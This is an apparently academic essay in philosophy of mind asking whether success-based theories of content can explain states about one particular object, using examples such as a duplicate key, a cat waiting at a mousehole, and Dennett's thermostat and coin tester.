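# Can a mind defined by successful action be about particular objects?

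## What it is for a state to be about one particular object

A state has intentionality, or aboutness, if it concerns something. A belief that the piano needs tuning is about the piano, and a wish that a mosquito would go away is about the mosquito. States include beliefs, desires, perceptions and memories, as well as the simpler inner conditions that guide an animal or a machine. A state's content is the condition under which it is true, accurate or satisfied, so the belief about the piano is true if and only if the piano needs tuning.

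On one family of theories in the philosophy of mind, a state counts as cognitive, and has the content it has, because acting on it succeeds. These theories are promising for a hungry animal that needs food of any sort. They are less obviously promising for a state about one particular object when another would have served as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates the problem with the question of what makes a thought about a sheep a thought about that particular sheep.

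### Objects that need not exist

The modern debate goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who claimed in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) that every mental phenomenon has an object, since whoever loves, loves something, and whoever judges affirms or denies something. He thought nothing physical was like this. In a 1911 appendix, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes at length, he observed that both terms of an ordinary relation must exist. If one thing is larger than another, for example, both exist. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. Brentano therefore wondered whether thinking of a thing is a relation at all, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

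Readers often conflate the two texts. Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that the 1874 book was not concerned with objects that don't exist. Brentano then took all objects of thought to be appearances within the act of thinking, so a thought of Pegasus posed no more of a problem than a thought of Paris. The problem arose when he accepted that thoughts can be about real things outside the mind.

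Roderick Chisholm argued in *Perceiving* (1957) that aboutness is not a physical relation between a state and its object. Physical relations such as sitting in, eating and shooting require both terms to exist, but a state can be about something that does not exist. Diogenes can sit in his tub only if there is a tub, but he can look for an honest man even if there are none. Chisholm stated this contrast as a test on sentences. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" leaves open whether any honest men exist, and so does its denial, whereas "Diogenes sits in his tub" implies that there is a tub. Much later work on content is an attempt to show that aboutness nevertheless has a natural basis.

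There is something else to notice about Diogenes. Any honest man would have ended his search.

### This one, or any one of the kind

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, distinguished two senses of wanting. Someone who wants a sloop may want a particular sloop, which is the relational sense, or may want only what Quine called "mere relief from slooplessness", which is the notional sense. The same distinction applies to belief. Most people believe that there are spies, but there is no particular person they believe to be a spy.

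A state is now usually said to have singular content if it concerns one particular object, so that no other would do, however similar. It has general content if any object that met a certain description would satisfy it. To tell the two apart, we can replace the object with another that serves the agent equally well, hold everything else fixed, and ask whether the state is still true or satisfied. If a buyer wants a sloop but has no particular one in mind, either of two sound sloops will satisfy his desire. But if he wants the very boat in which he learned to sail, a perfect replica won't satisfy it, even if he never finds out.

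The test needs care when only one thing fits a description. Probably only Gandhi fits "the Indian nationalist leader assassinated on 30 January 1948". But the belief that whoever fits those words was a lawyer is still general, because if another Indian nationalist leader had been assassinated that day instead, its truth would have depended on him. The replacement used in the test must therefore take over whatever features the description mentions. The truth of a belief about Gandhi himself would still depend on Gandhi after such a replacement.

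The replacement test swaps one object for another, which is different from swapping names for one object. In Quine's example, Ralph suspects a man in a brown hat of spying and thinks well of a grey-haired man he once saw at the beach. He does not know that they are the same man, Ortcutt. Only the description under which Ralph thinks of Ortcutt varies, so a theory might handle this example well and still fail the replacement test.

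The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which nobody can have a singular thought unless its object exists. If this is right, the feature that impressed Chisholm, that a state can be about something that doesn't exist, belongs most plainly to general states like Diogenes' quest. Singular states raise a different problem. The object exists, but so do others like it, and something has to make the state about that object rather than the others.

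### What a state is for

A state's purpose is different from its object. Suppose a woman keeps a spare key under a flowerpot. The purpose of her belief that the key is there is to get her into the house when she has locked herself out, but the belief is about the key. One day a neighbour borrows the key, drops it down a drain, and leaves an exact duplicate under the pot without telling her. That evening the woman lifts the pot, takes the duplicate and opens her door.

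The belief has served its purpose perfectly, but whether it was true depends on its content, which we can't determine from anything she did at the door. It was true if she believed only that a key to the house lay under the pot, but false if she believed, of the key she had put there, that it was still there, because that key is in the drain.

### Target, content and error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing along a street as a cat. The target of a state is the thing it applies to on a given occasion, which here is the paper. The content is *cat*. Because the paper is not a cat, the content does not match the target, and the state misrepresents the paper. The question "What is the state about?" now has two reasonable answers, since the target is that particular piece of paper, while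 the content is general and fits any cat. A theory must therefore explain how a state gets its target as well as how it gets its content, and most of the literature is about content.

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, used a chess machine to make the distinction between target and content precise. To evaluate a series of moves in an endgame, the machine needs to represent the position they would produce. It instead represents a different position, which is a stalemate, and so rejects the moves as leading to stalemate. The target was the position after the moves, but the content was the stalemate position. The same representation would have been correct if the machine had used it for a board that was actually in that stalemate. According to Cummins, the function of the mechanism that produces a representation, together with the state of the world, fixes the target.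 For example, the target of a mechanism for tracking the current position is whatever position is on the board. Something independent of this has to fix the content, because if either determined the other, they would always match and there could be no error.

Philosophers often treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing, because without the possibility of error there is no content. If a representation has all and only cats in its extension, then applying it to a dog must be a mistake. If every application instead extended the meaning automatically, the representation would mean "cat or dog", or "cat or dog or crumpled paper", and its user could never get anything wrong.

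Error and practical failure do not always coincide. In his chapter *More about Error*, Cummins describes a field mouse that must tell hawks from crows, where crows are far more common. A quick recognition system that often takes crows for hawks, but never hawks for crows, is less accurate than a slower, more careful one, yet it may serve the mouse better. Cummins concludes that accuracy is distinct from effectiveness. He also concedes a point that a defender of purpose will want to keep, which is that the benefit comes from the system as a whole. Each time the mouse takes a crow for a hawk, it wastes time and energy, so the single error is still a small practical loss.

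### Three kinds of account

On a purpose-only account, the facts about goals, use and successful action settle everything about what a state is about. That is, if two cases agree in the agent's goals, in how it uses its states, and in which actions would succeed in which circumstances, they cannot differ in what any of its states is about. This is a stronger claim than that purposes matter to content, which nearly everyone grants. Success semantics, on which a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the actions based on it succeed, is one such account.

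Teleosemantic accounts derive content from functions. A mechanism's function is usually understood as what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured it for doing. A thing can have a function it fails to perform. For example, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a mechanism whose function is to produce accurate states can produce an inaccurate one.

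On representational accounts, content also requires a relation between the state and its object, such as causation, information or structural match, that use alone does not supply. On a causal theory, for instance, a thought is about Gandhi rather than a lookalike, however close the resemblance, because its causal history leads back to Gandhi. Cummins draws the line between representational and use theories more strictly than most, since he counts causal theories among those that reduce meaning to use.

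### The argument from equally useful objects

The worry about purpose-only accounts can now take the form of an argument.

1. Whether acting on a state succeeds depends only on what the object acted on does for the agent.
2. Different objects can do the same for the agent.
3. So success does not select one of those objects as the one the state is about.
4. Some states are about one of those objects and not about the others.
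5. So something besides success settles what those states are about.

In the flowerpot case, both keys open the door. If the woman's belief was about the key in the drain, the fact that the door opens cannot be what made it about that key.

A defender of the purpose-only account can most easily dispute premise 1. Success depends on goals, and some goals involve a particular object. If the woman wants back the key that her late husband cut, the duplicate doesn't meet her goal even if it turns smoothly in the lock, just as a replica doesn't meet the goal of the man who wants his old sloop. Success then depends partly on which object the person gets. But wanting that key is itself a state about one particular object, so we can still ask what makes the want about that key.

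Chisholm raised a version of this question with the example of Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station. Suppose we define his expectation as a bodily state that would be fulfilled if he met her and disrupted if he did not. But Jones might meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or meet someone else and take her for his aunt. His satisfaction or surprise would depend on who he thought he had met, not on who it actually was. We can add that he must recognise his aunt, but recognising her is another state about her, so the definition assumes what it was supposed to explain. Chisholm made a similar demand of R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1946 had defined belief by the actions that would satisfy the believer if the belief were true. Chisholm replied that if this definition is to remove aboutness, it needs an account of wishing that does not already contain it.

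The purpose-only theorist can also resist premise 2 by arguing that two objects which serve equally well today will differ in some possible future use. For example, the duplicate key may snap in a frost. This reply helps only if the differences fall within the agent's actual goals and uses, and it is not clear that they always do.

The boldest reply is to deny premise 4 and say that the woman believed only that some key to the house was under the pot, and that her belief only seemed to be about a particular key. This reply is defensible for simple creatures. Chisholm allowed that some of the expectations we attribute to infants and animals might be nothing more than reinforcement and frustration. The reply is much harder to accept for Jones, who surely expects his aunt and not just anyone who would pass for her.

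Teleosemantic theorists can accept both premises and the conclusion as claims about present success. They add an appeal to history, specifically to what the mechanism was for, and they dispute any attempt to extend premise 1 to that history. If all that ever mattered in the past was what objects did for the agent's ancestors, the same argument applies to the history too. Representational theorists accept the argument as it stands. They must name the missing relation and show that it picks out one object where success picked out several. Resemblance, for example, does not do this, since a picture of Gandhi also resembles his lookalikes.

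Which of these positions is right may well vary with the creature and the state. So of any animal, person or machine that acts on a state, it is worth asking:

- Which object, if any, is the state about?
- What makes it that object and not another that would have served as well?
- Could the state be wrong about it?

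## A cat waiting at an empty mousehole

Chisholm asked for an account of wanting that does not already contain aboutness. One candidate came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purpose by how a thing behaves towards its surroundings, regardless of what it is made of or whether it has a mind. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The definition works best in cases like the gunner's, where the target is one particular aircraft.

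### Steering towards an object

The 1943 definition counts behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its own movement is not purposeful because it does not move towards a final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does, since it moves towards hitting its target, so its movement is purposeful.

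Negative feedback makes the difference. In negative feedback, signals from the goal reduce the gap between the thing's present state and its final state. Suppose a torpedo homes on the noise of a ship's propellers. Its final state is contact with the ship. At first the noise comes from ten degrees to the left of the torpedo's heading, and those ten degrees are the error. The rudder turns the torpedo left until the noise comes from straight ahead. The error is then zero, and the rudder straightens. When the ship changes course, the noise comes from a new angle and the rudder turns again. This continues until the torpedo hits the ship or runs out of fuel.

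The loop can also fail if each correction overshoots and the next one has to be larger, because the machine then swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

The definition clearly identifies the torpedo's goal as the ship whose noise steers it and whose position the final condition mentions. If a second, louder ship crosses the torpedo's path and the torpedo turns to follow it, that ship now steers it. The goal has therefore changed, and the torpedo is not chasing the wrong ship in any sense. The same is true if it follows a decoy. The crew who fired it will say that the decoy fooled it, but they are judging it by their own purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful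 and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, distinguished such purposes from the machine's own goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their point that a weapon's organisation might direct it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions.

So feedback can connect a machine to one particular object without any inner picture of it. The drawback is that the machine can miss its object but can never mistake another object for it.

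### No mouse, or too many

The 1943 paper describes a cat chasing a mouse that is actually there. The cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be, which the paper classes as a simple form of prediction. The philosopher Israel Scheffler considered a different case in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). As Tugby recounts it, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out.

A cat may wait for a mouse when there is no mouse in the hole, and its waiting is as purposive as anything else it does. But the definition requires a correlation in space with another object, and here there is no other object. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that the definition's crucial word, "correlation", is never defined. He took it in its ordinary sense, in which correlated things stand in some mutual relation. If he is right, Brentano's observation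 that both terms of an ordinary relation must exist is a problem for the definition. The appeal to feedback does not help either, because Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a thing needs signals from its goal at some time in order to attain it, and there is no mouse to send them.

A defender can point out that the definition requires only that we can *interpret* the behaviour as directed to a final condition. That condition might be that the cat has caught some mouse or other, and it can be the goal even if the cat never catches one. I think this is the best reading of the definition for the cat's case. But on this reading, a goal no longer requires the actual relation to an actual object that made one ship the torpedo's goal, and we still have to explain what makes one interpretation of a motionless cat better than another.

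Once we allow goals that are never reached, the cat's crouch is consistent with many goals. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. In his example, the cat may be after a mouse, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared. The difficulty also arises among things of the same kind. Suppose three mice live behind the wall and any of them would make a good supper. There are then three ways for the cat to end up with a mouse, and its posture gives us no reason to pick one over the others.

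The sensible reply is that an ordinary hungry cat isn't waiting for any particular mouse, just as Quine's buyer who wants relief from slooplessness wants no particular sloop. When a mouse comes out and the cat chases it, signals from that mouse guide the chase, so the cat then has a particular object, as the torpedo does. The hard case is a cat that saw one mouse run into the hole and is apparently waiting for that mouse. If a different mouse comes out first and the cat pounces on it, the pounce doesn't show whether the cat was waiting for any mouse at all or mistook this one for the mouse it saw.

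### What the cat would have done

Later writers in the cybernetic tradition, including Braithwaite, whom Chisholm criticised, tried to describe goal-directed behaviour more exactly. The two signs of such behaviour are plasticity and persistence. A falcon's hunting is plastic because it can reach its prey from many starting points, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey swerves or something gets in the way. We can describe both features without using words like "goal".

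These theories identify the goal from the outcomes that similar behaviour has reached in the past, so they don't easily account for a goal that an animal rarely or never reaches. The obvious repair is to consider what would have happened in other circumstances. On the simplest version Tugby discusses, the cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse by persistent means had one appeared. This condition can be met without an actual mouse, so it covers the case of the empty hole.

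It also gives some wrong answers. Suppose that whenever a mouse appears, the cat's owner puts down some salmon, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. Then the cat would not have caught a mouse if one had appeared, although it was waiting for one. We might adapt the philosopher David Lewis's proposal about dispositions such as fragility, and stipulate that the cat keeps the relevant psychological and physical properties long enough to finish the hunt. But interference can also come from outside the animal. Tugby imagines strange shadows that regularly disorientate a bird of prey, so that it wounds its prey but never kills it. What the bird would do suggests that its goal is to wound, although its goal is to kill.

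We can't list every possible obstacle the analysis would need to exclude, and if we define an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome, the analysis amounts only to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Tugby does not claim to have shown that no such analysis could work, but he thinks these difficulties make it worth asking whether goal-directedness is a real property that explains what the cat would do and does not reduce to it. It may be such a property, but a purpose-only theorist who accepts this has taken direction towards a goal as basic, and Chisholm wanted it explained.

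Even a flawless version of the conditional would not resolve the hard case. The cat would catch the mouse it saw if that mouse came out, and it would catch the mouse's sibling if the sibling came out. Both conditionals are true whether the cat is waiting for the mouse it saw or for any mouse at all.

### Content from the guidance of action

The cyberneticists defined purpose but offered no theory of content. Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, discusses two later theories of content. Both hold that something is a representation because of its role in guiding action. This is stronger than the claim that representations are *for* guiding action, which few people would deny. Cars, for example, are for covering long distances, but that is not what makes them cars, since trains do it too.

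Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg's guidance theory holds that a mental token represents a thing for a subject if and only if the subject standardly uses tokens of that type to guide its actions with respect to that thing. On Gładziejewski's reconstruction, an action must meet three conditions to count as being "with respect to" a thing. It must make sense in light of a motivating reason. It must unfold as though the subject assumed that the token carried information about the thing. And the thing must be the focus of the change the action is meant to bring about, which means that feedback channels monitor the thing throughout.

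Because of the word "standardly", the state that keeps the cat at the hole can represent mice even when no mouse is there, since states of that type have guided the cat to mice on other days. But this explains only how the state represents mice in general, not one particular mouse. The monitoring condition can pick out one mouse, as it picks out one ship for the torpedo, but only while there is a mouse to monitor, and the cat at the empty hole can monitor only the hole.

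On this theory, a representation is in error if the action it guided failed in its intent, at least partly because of that guidance. So if a cat waits at a mousehole and catches nothing, the state that kept it there was mistaken. This seems right if the hole was empty. But if a mouse was asleep inside, the theory still seems to count the state as mistaken, because it guided the same failed wait, even though the cat was right that there was a mouse in the hole. Anderson and Rosenberg could reply that the state meant that a mouse was about to come out, not just that one was inside. That would fix this case, but it fits the content to whatever would have made the action succeed, so the state could hardly be true when the action fails or false when it succeeds.

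Mark Bickhard's interactivism starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves going. A candle flame does this too, but only in one way, by vaporising the wax that feeds it. An organism can change what it does when conditions change. A bacterium, for example, swims when it is moving towards more sugar and tumbles when it is moving towards less. An animal with several options needs inner states that indicate which actions are available, and each action succeeds only under certain conditions. Bickhard says that the indicated action presupposes those conditions, and he takes them to be the state's content. The simplest contents are something like "circumstances affording this action, now".

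This account handles the missing mouse well. The cat's state indicates that waiting and pouncing will succeed, which presupposes a mouse within reach, and that presupposition is false. No relation to an actual mouse is needed. However, any mouse of the right sort would make the presupposition true. Bickhard thinks that animals build representations of stable physical objects out of these simpler ones. But if they can build only from conditions of success, and two mice offer exactly the same meals and chases, it is hard to see how the resulting representation could be about one mouse and not the other.

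Bickhard thinks the great advantage of his theory is that it explains how an animal can discover its own errors. If a state were instead accurate because it corresponded to the world, the animal would apparently need a second state to check whether the first one corresponded, a third to check the second, and so on. On interactivism, the cat pounces, catches nothing, and thereby has evidence that its state was false. This is an advantage when an error has practical consequences. But the woman with the duplicate key could go on opening her door with it for years, and if she was wrong about which key it was, she would never find out by failing to open the door.

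Barandiaran and Rama's more recent theory, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also bases the norms of behaviour on self-maintenance, whereas most teleosemantic work bases them on evolutionary history. They treat goals as transient attractors, temporary patterns that an organism's sensing and moving tend to settle into. A cat's activity can tend towards a capture even when there is nothing to capture. But as with Bickhard's presuppositions, something else would have to make it the capture of one particular mouse.

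### A guide, a trail and a map

Gładziejewski argues that guiding action is not enough to make something a representation. He borrows a test from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks whether a supposed representation does a job in its system that is recognisably the job of representing. Many things fail this test, including the firing pin of a gun. The pin responds reliably to the trigger, and is useful because it does, but it doesn't represent the trigger as pulled. We understand the gun completely once we know which parts push which others.

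Gładziejewski's main example against Bickhard is a simulated agent that Randall Beer studied in 2003. Simulated evolution had produced a small neural network, connected to a virtual eye, that moved the agent from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. When Beer analysed the network, he found no model of the surroundings, and no internal state that varied systematically and exclusively with circles or with diamonds. He concluded that the agent represented nothing. By Bickhard's criteria, however, it does represent, because patterns of activity in the network precede each action and can lead to it, and each action has conditions under which it succeeds. Gładziejewski argues that accepting this result and saying Beer was wrong would stretch the word "representation" until it was no longer useful.

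Gładziejewski argues against Anderson and Rosenberg using their own example, a frog that snaps at flies. They hold that the frog's brain activity represents flies partly because the stimulus and response can be mismatched. Bits of paper also set off the activity, and after surgery a frog may snap at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski replies that the paper and the fly share the properties that trigger the reflex, such as being small and dark and moving in a certain way. He adds that the surgery only rewires a causal chain, which one can also do to a light switch without making it represent anything.

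A system's ability to detect its errors may not be enough to make it a representer. Two robots without representations could both use feedback, one to correct its movements as it makes them and the other to adjust its network for next time. Gładziejewski sees no reason why the delay should turn the second robot into a representer. Each robot has detected a practical failure, which is a failure of representation only if a representation was guiding the robot to begin with.

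Three people have to cross a city they do not know. One follows a local, another follows a trail of little red balls that happens to run the right way, and the third uses a map. All three are guided by something, but only the third is using a representation, and Gładziejewski thinks this is because her success depends on a correspondence between the map and the streets. This correspondence is structural, meaning that relations between parts of the map match relations between parts of the city. If we altered the map so that it matched less well, she would be more likely to get lost. He therefore proposes two factors: a representation guides action, and it does so successfully because its structure matches that of what it represents.

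The proposal gives an attractive account of how the cat can be wrong about a mouse that isn't there. Suppose the cat has something like an inner map of the kitchen, with a mouse marked behind the wall. The kitchen exists, and the map is wrong about it because it marks a mouse that the kitchen does not contain.

But a match of structure picks out one object no better than resemblance does, since one map would match two towns with the same street plan. Gładziejewski offers a theory of what makes something work as a representation, which he distinguishes from a theory of what settles its content. He agrees with Anderson and Rosenberg that an inner model is tied to a particular thing when the subject uses the model to guide its actions with respect to that thing. In Cummins's terms, use supplies the target, and structure supplies the content, which may or may not fit the target. So even this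 representational account relies on use to pick out a particular object, and neither use nor structure has so far explained how the waiting cat can have in mind the particular mouse it saw.

### Directed at things without representing them

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree that guiding action does not make a state a representation, but they don't think simple minds need representations. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that basic minds, which include those of many animals and much of our own perceiving and acting, can target specific things without having content. Nothing in such a mind is true, false, accurate or inaccurate. Their main argument is what they call the Hard Problem of Content. One thing can vary reliably with another, as the number of rings in a tree varies with its age, without being true or false of it. They think naturalistic theories have not explained how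 a state that varies with something comes to be true or false of it.

Hutto and Myin explain targeting by the same history that teleosemantics uses to explain what a response represents, but they don't treat the response as representing anything. On their account, the cat's waiting is directed at mice because of how past dealings with mice shaped cats in general and this cat in particular. That history is the same whether or not there is a mouse in the hole tonight. If there is none, the cat has waited in vain, but no state of the cat was false.

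A defender of teleosemantics will say that this gives up too early. Suppose the state that keeps the cat at the hole can do its job in the normal way only if there is a mouse inside. Then the state has a condition that it may or may not meet, and its function explains why it ought to meet it. The defender will say that a truth condition requires nothing more. Hutto and Myin answer that failing to perform a function is not the same as being false. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. They add that content presents a thing in one way and not another, whereas selection favours cats that catch mice however we describe the mice. The heart example seems to me to show only that having a function is not enough for content. Some functions may still be enough, and a teleosemantic theorist will say that hearts lack the right kind.

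Marcin Miłkowski, in *The Hard Problem of Content: Solved (Long Ago)* (2015), argues that naturalistic theories had already gone beyond mere covariation, and he accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. They accept that people who use language have contentful thoughts, but by the standards they apply to cats, language should fail too, and nobody's thoughts would have content. If those standards are too strict for language, they may also be too strict for cats. Hutto and Glenda Satne, in *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015), answer this sort of worry by holding that content arises with social practices in which people hold one another to standards for making claims, and that contentless directedness allowed creatures to develop such practices. This explains why language might be special, but someone still has to show in detail how creatures without content could have started holding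 one another to any standard.

Radical enactivists also have an answer to the map. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-based cognition* (2021), argue that a brain can exploit a structural similarity without thereby having any content. A door key, for example, works because the cuts along its edge match the pins in the lock, and it works less well if we file them down, but the key isn't accurate or inaccurate about the lock. A defender of the two-factor proposal would have to say that the map guides a choice of route and the key guides nothing. That is a fair reply, but it makes content depend largely on action again.

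Our question bears on Hutto and Myin differently, because "specific" can mean specific to a kind or to a particular object. The history of cats explains why the waiting is directed at mice and not at moths, but these are kinds. Seeing and chasing a mouse connects the cat to a particular mouse, but only while the chase lasts. To explain how the waiting cat is directed at the mouse it saw, Hutto and Myin could appeal to a much shorter history, the encounter an hour ago. They would then have to explain why that encounter, and not the cat's many earlier ones, determines which mouse it is waiting for. They would also have to explain what happens if the other mouse comes out and the cat eats it. The cat has eaten, so it has not failed in any practical way. If it has nevertheless made a mistake, the mistake is about which mouse it caught, and it is hard to describe that mistake without saying that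 the cat took one mouse for another.

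## A thermostat and the room it controls

If we say that the cat took one mouse for another, we credit it with a belief about which mouse it caught. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that such a claim is true if it belongs to the best way of predicting what the cat will do. He called this method the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by this method is a believer in the fullest sense.

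We can also predict what a thing will do from the physical stance, using its material make-up and the laws of physics, or from the design stance, assuming that it will work as designed. The design stance lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance is most useful when these methods are impractical. Nobody predicts a chess computer's next move by tracing its circuits, but we can narrow its many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen by asking which ones would help it win.

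Dennett excludes the lectern, although the definition may seem to cover everything. A lectern behaves just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but he argues that we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. He is more willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler as soon as it "believes" the room is warm enough.

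### What each new sensor rules out

A bare thermostat has a few states that we might call beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Dennett thinks even this goes too far, since the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If we connected the same mechanism to different inputs and outputs, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can safely ascribe to it only the schematic belief that a certain thing is too much one way or the other and that a certain action would correct it.

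Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its inner states more to do and reduces the number of other jobs it could take over. Eventually, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and "about this very room", partly because of where it is and what it acts on, and partly because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work.

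The improvements make it plausible that the device is concerned with heating and not with trains, but it is less clear how they tie it to one particular room. Suppose two empty one-room flats, numbers 12 and 14, match in every respect that the device can detect. Each has its own boiler, and the device is in flat 12. Each new sensor rules out rooms that differ from flat 12 in what it registers, but none rules out flat 14, which does not differ in those ways. In general, if two rooms match in everything that a device can register or affect, the device will work in both or in neither, however many sensors it has. Dennett partly concedes this when he says that complexity dictates a single interpretation in practice but never in principle.

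Adding a sensor that reads the device's exact coordinates would rule out flat 14. But if the landlord demolished flat 12 and built another room on the same spot, the new room would fit too. The device would have beliefs about whatever room stands at those coordinates. Their content would be general, even though only one room happens to satisfy it, like the content of a belief about whoever fits a description of Gandhi.

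Dennett gives a better explanation of why the simple thermostat's state is about one particular boiler, which is that someone has fastened the thermostat to it. Similarly, he says, a person's belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in their own cellar, and not a replica elsewhere, because of their "actual embedding in the world". But if a cable is enough to make a state about one boiler, then the simplest thermostat's state is about its boiler as definitely as the most elaborate one's is. The connection explains why the state is about this particular boiler, while complexity helps explain why it is about boilers at all.

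Whether a purpose-only theorist can accept this answer depends on how we describe use. If we say only that each thermostat starts a boiler when a room is cold, identical thermostats in the two flats use their states in the same way. If we say that one starts the boiler in flat 12 and the other starts the boiler in flat 14, their uses differ, and use picks out a particular object. We are entitled to the more specific description, but it picks out the object through a causal connection, which is what the representational theorist wanted to add.

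### Moving the device overnight

Suppose an electrician switches the device off one night, moves it from flat 12 to flat 14 and wires it up as before. Its memory contains a record that the window blew open in March, which happened in flat 12 but not in flat 14. In the morning the device registers that the room is cold and starts the boiler.

A causal theorist would say that the reading and the record are each about the flat that caused them. This morning's reading is therefore about flat 14, while the record of the window is still about flat 12 and still true. The device makes a mistake only when it combines the two, for example by closing the shutters in flat 14 early as if the window had blown open there.

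A historical theorist would ask what the device is for. If its makers designed it to heat whatever room it is in, then its function is now to heat flat 14, and this morning's reading is accurate. But if the device spent a year adjusting its settings to flat 12 and kept those that worked there, we might say that its readings have the function of tracking flat 12, and that it is now wrong about a room it no longer controls. We can't use its past successes to choose between these descriptions, because every success in flat 12 was also a success in the room the device was in at the time.

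Dennett's remark about the boiler implies that the morning's reading is about flat 14 as soon as the electrician has finished. The record of the window is a harder case for him, because one interpreter may take it to be about flat 12, and therefore true, while another takes it to be about the room the device is in, and therefore false. If the device never learns of the move, both interpreters predict the same behaviour. Dennett accepts that rival interpretations may be equally good, and holds that in some such cases there is no fact about exactly what the believer believes.

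He could say more about a device that can learn that it has moved. If it keeps track of places, it will then assign the record to its earlier room and stop closing the shutters early. Of the two interpreters, only the one who took the record to be about flat 12 would have predicted this. So complexity matters, because it can enable a device to treat two rooms as two even when it can't tell them apart. But an identical device that moved from flat 14 to flat 12 would revise its own record in the same way, and that record would be about flat 14. The disposition to revise is evidence that a record is about one earlier room, but which room that is depends on where the device has been.

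*Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, discusses Dennett's problem of two Shakey's Pizza Parlors and suggests a working rule for cases like this. A program should assume that a name used in two places refers to one thing, and replace it with two names if the situation turns out to be less clear. The rule is sensible engineering, but splitting the name corrects a mistake only if the program had already applied it to two things, so we still need to explain what made its earlier uses about two things.

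### Coins in Panama and water on Twin Earth

Dennett's example of a relocated machine is the coin tester in an American drinks machine, which enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. It also enters that state for some worthless slugs, and those responses count as errors because its owners want it to accept quarters. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and composition as quarters, so standard machines can't tell them apart. If someone ships the tester to Panama to accept balboas, an American quarter then counts as a slug, although nothing inside the tester has changed.

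Dennett says that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the tester for its ability to detect balboas, it is right about the first balboa someone inserts. If the tester arrived by mistake or coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing, and its state acquires the new meaning only after somebody puts it to use. This fits awkwardly with what he says about the boiler, where fastening the thermostat to it seemed to be enough. If the electrician went to the wrong flat, the rule for coins suggests that the morning's reading is not yet about flat 14, even though the device is already heating it.

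The coin tester also differs from the thermostat in that it never matters which quarter it gets. Moving it changes which *kind* of coin its state is about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar issue about kinds with Twin Earth, an imagined planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. If someone swapped you with your replica there while you slept, neither of you would notice. Yet Putnam argued that before the swap, your word "water" referred to our liquid and your replica's referred to theirs, even though the two of you had matching inner workings.

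McCarthy remarked that any chemist would deny that Twin Earth's liquid is possible, since no other compound of the known elementary particles could pass for water even with a layman. The remark does not help with particular objects, because we make duplicate keys and nearly identical flats all the time. Dennett's version of Twin Earth includes a replica of your neighbour, down to the scuff marks on the shoes, but your beliefs about your neighbour are not about the replica.

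### Does anything deeper settle it?

Many philosophers accept Dennett's treatment of the coin tester because they think its states get their meaning from the people who use it, but they think human beings are different. Suppose Jones is taken without his knowledge to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and he sees a schmorse. These philosophers hold that there is a fact about whether he falsely believes that he sees a horse or truly believes that he sees a schmorse, even if that fact is hard to discover.

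Dennett denies that there must be such a fact. He imagines a robot designed to keep its sleeping owner alive until 2401, which has to plan, learn and negotiate with other robots along the way. He argues that if the robot's states have only borrowed meaning because it is an artefact, then so do ours, since natural selection made us as survival machines for our genes. On his view, if a person's purpose and circumstances fit two interpretations equally well, nothing further inside the person makes one of them correct.

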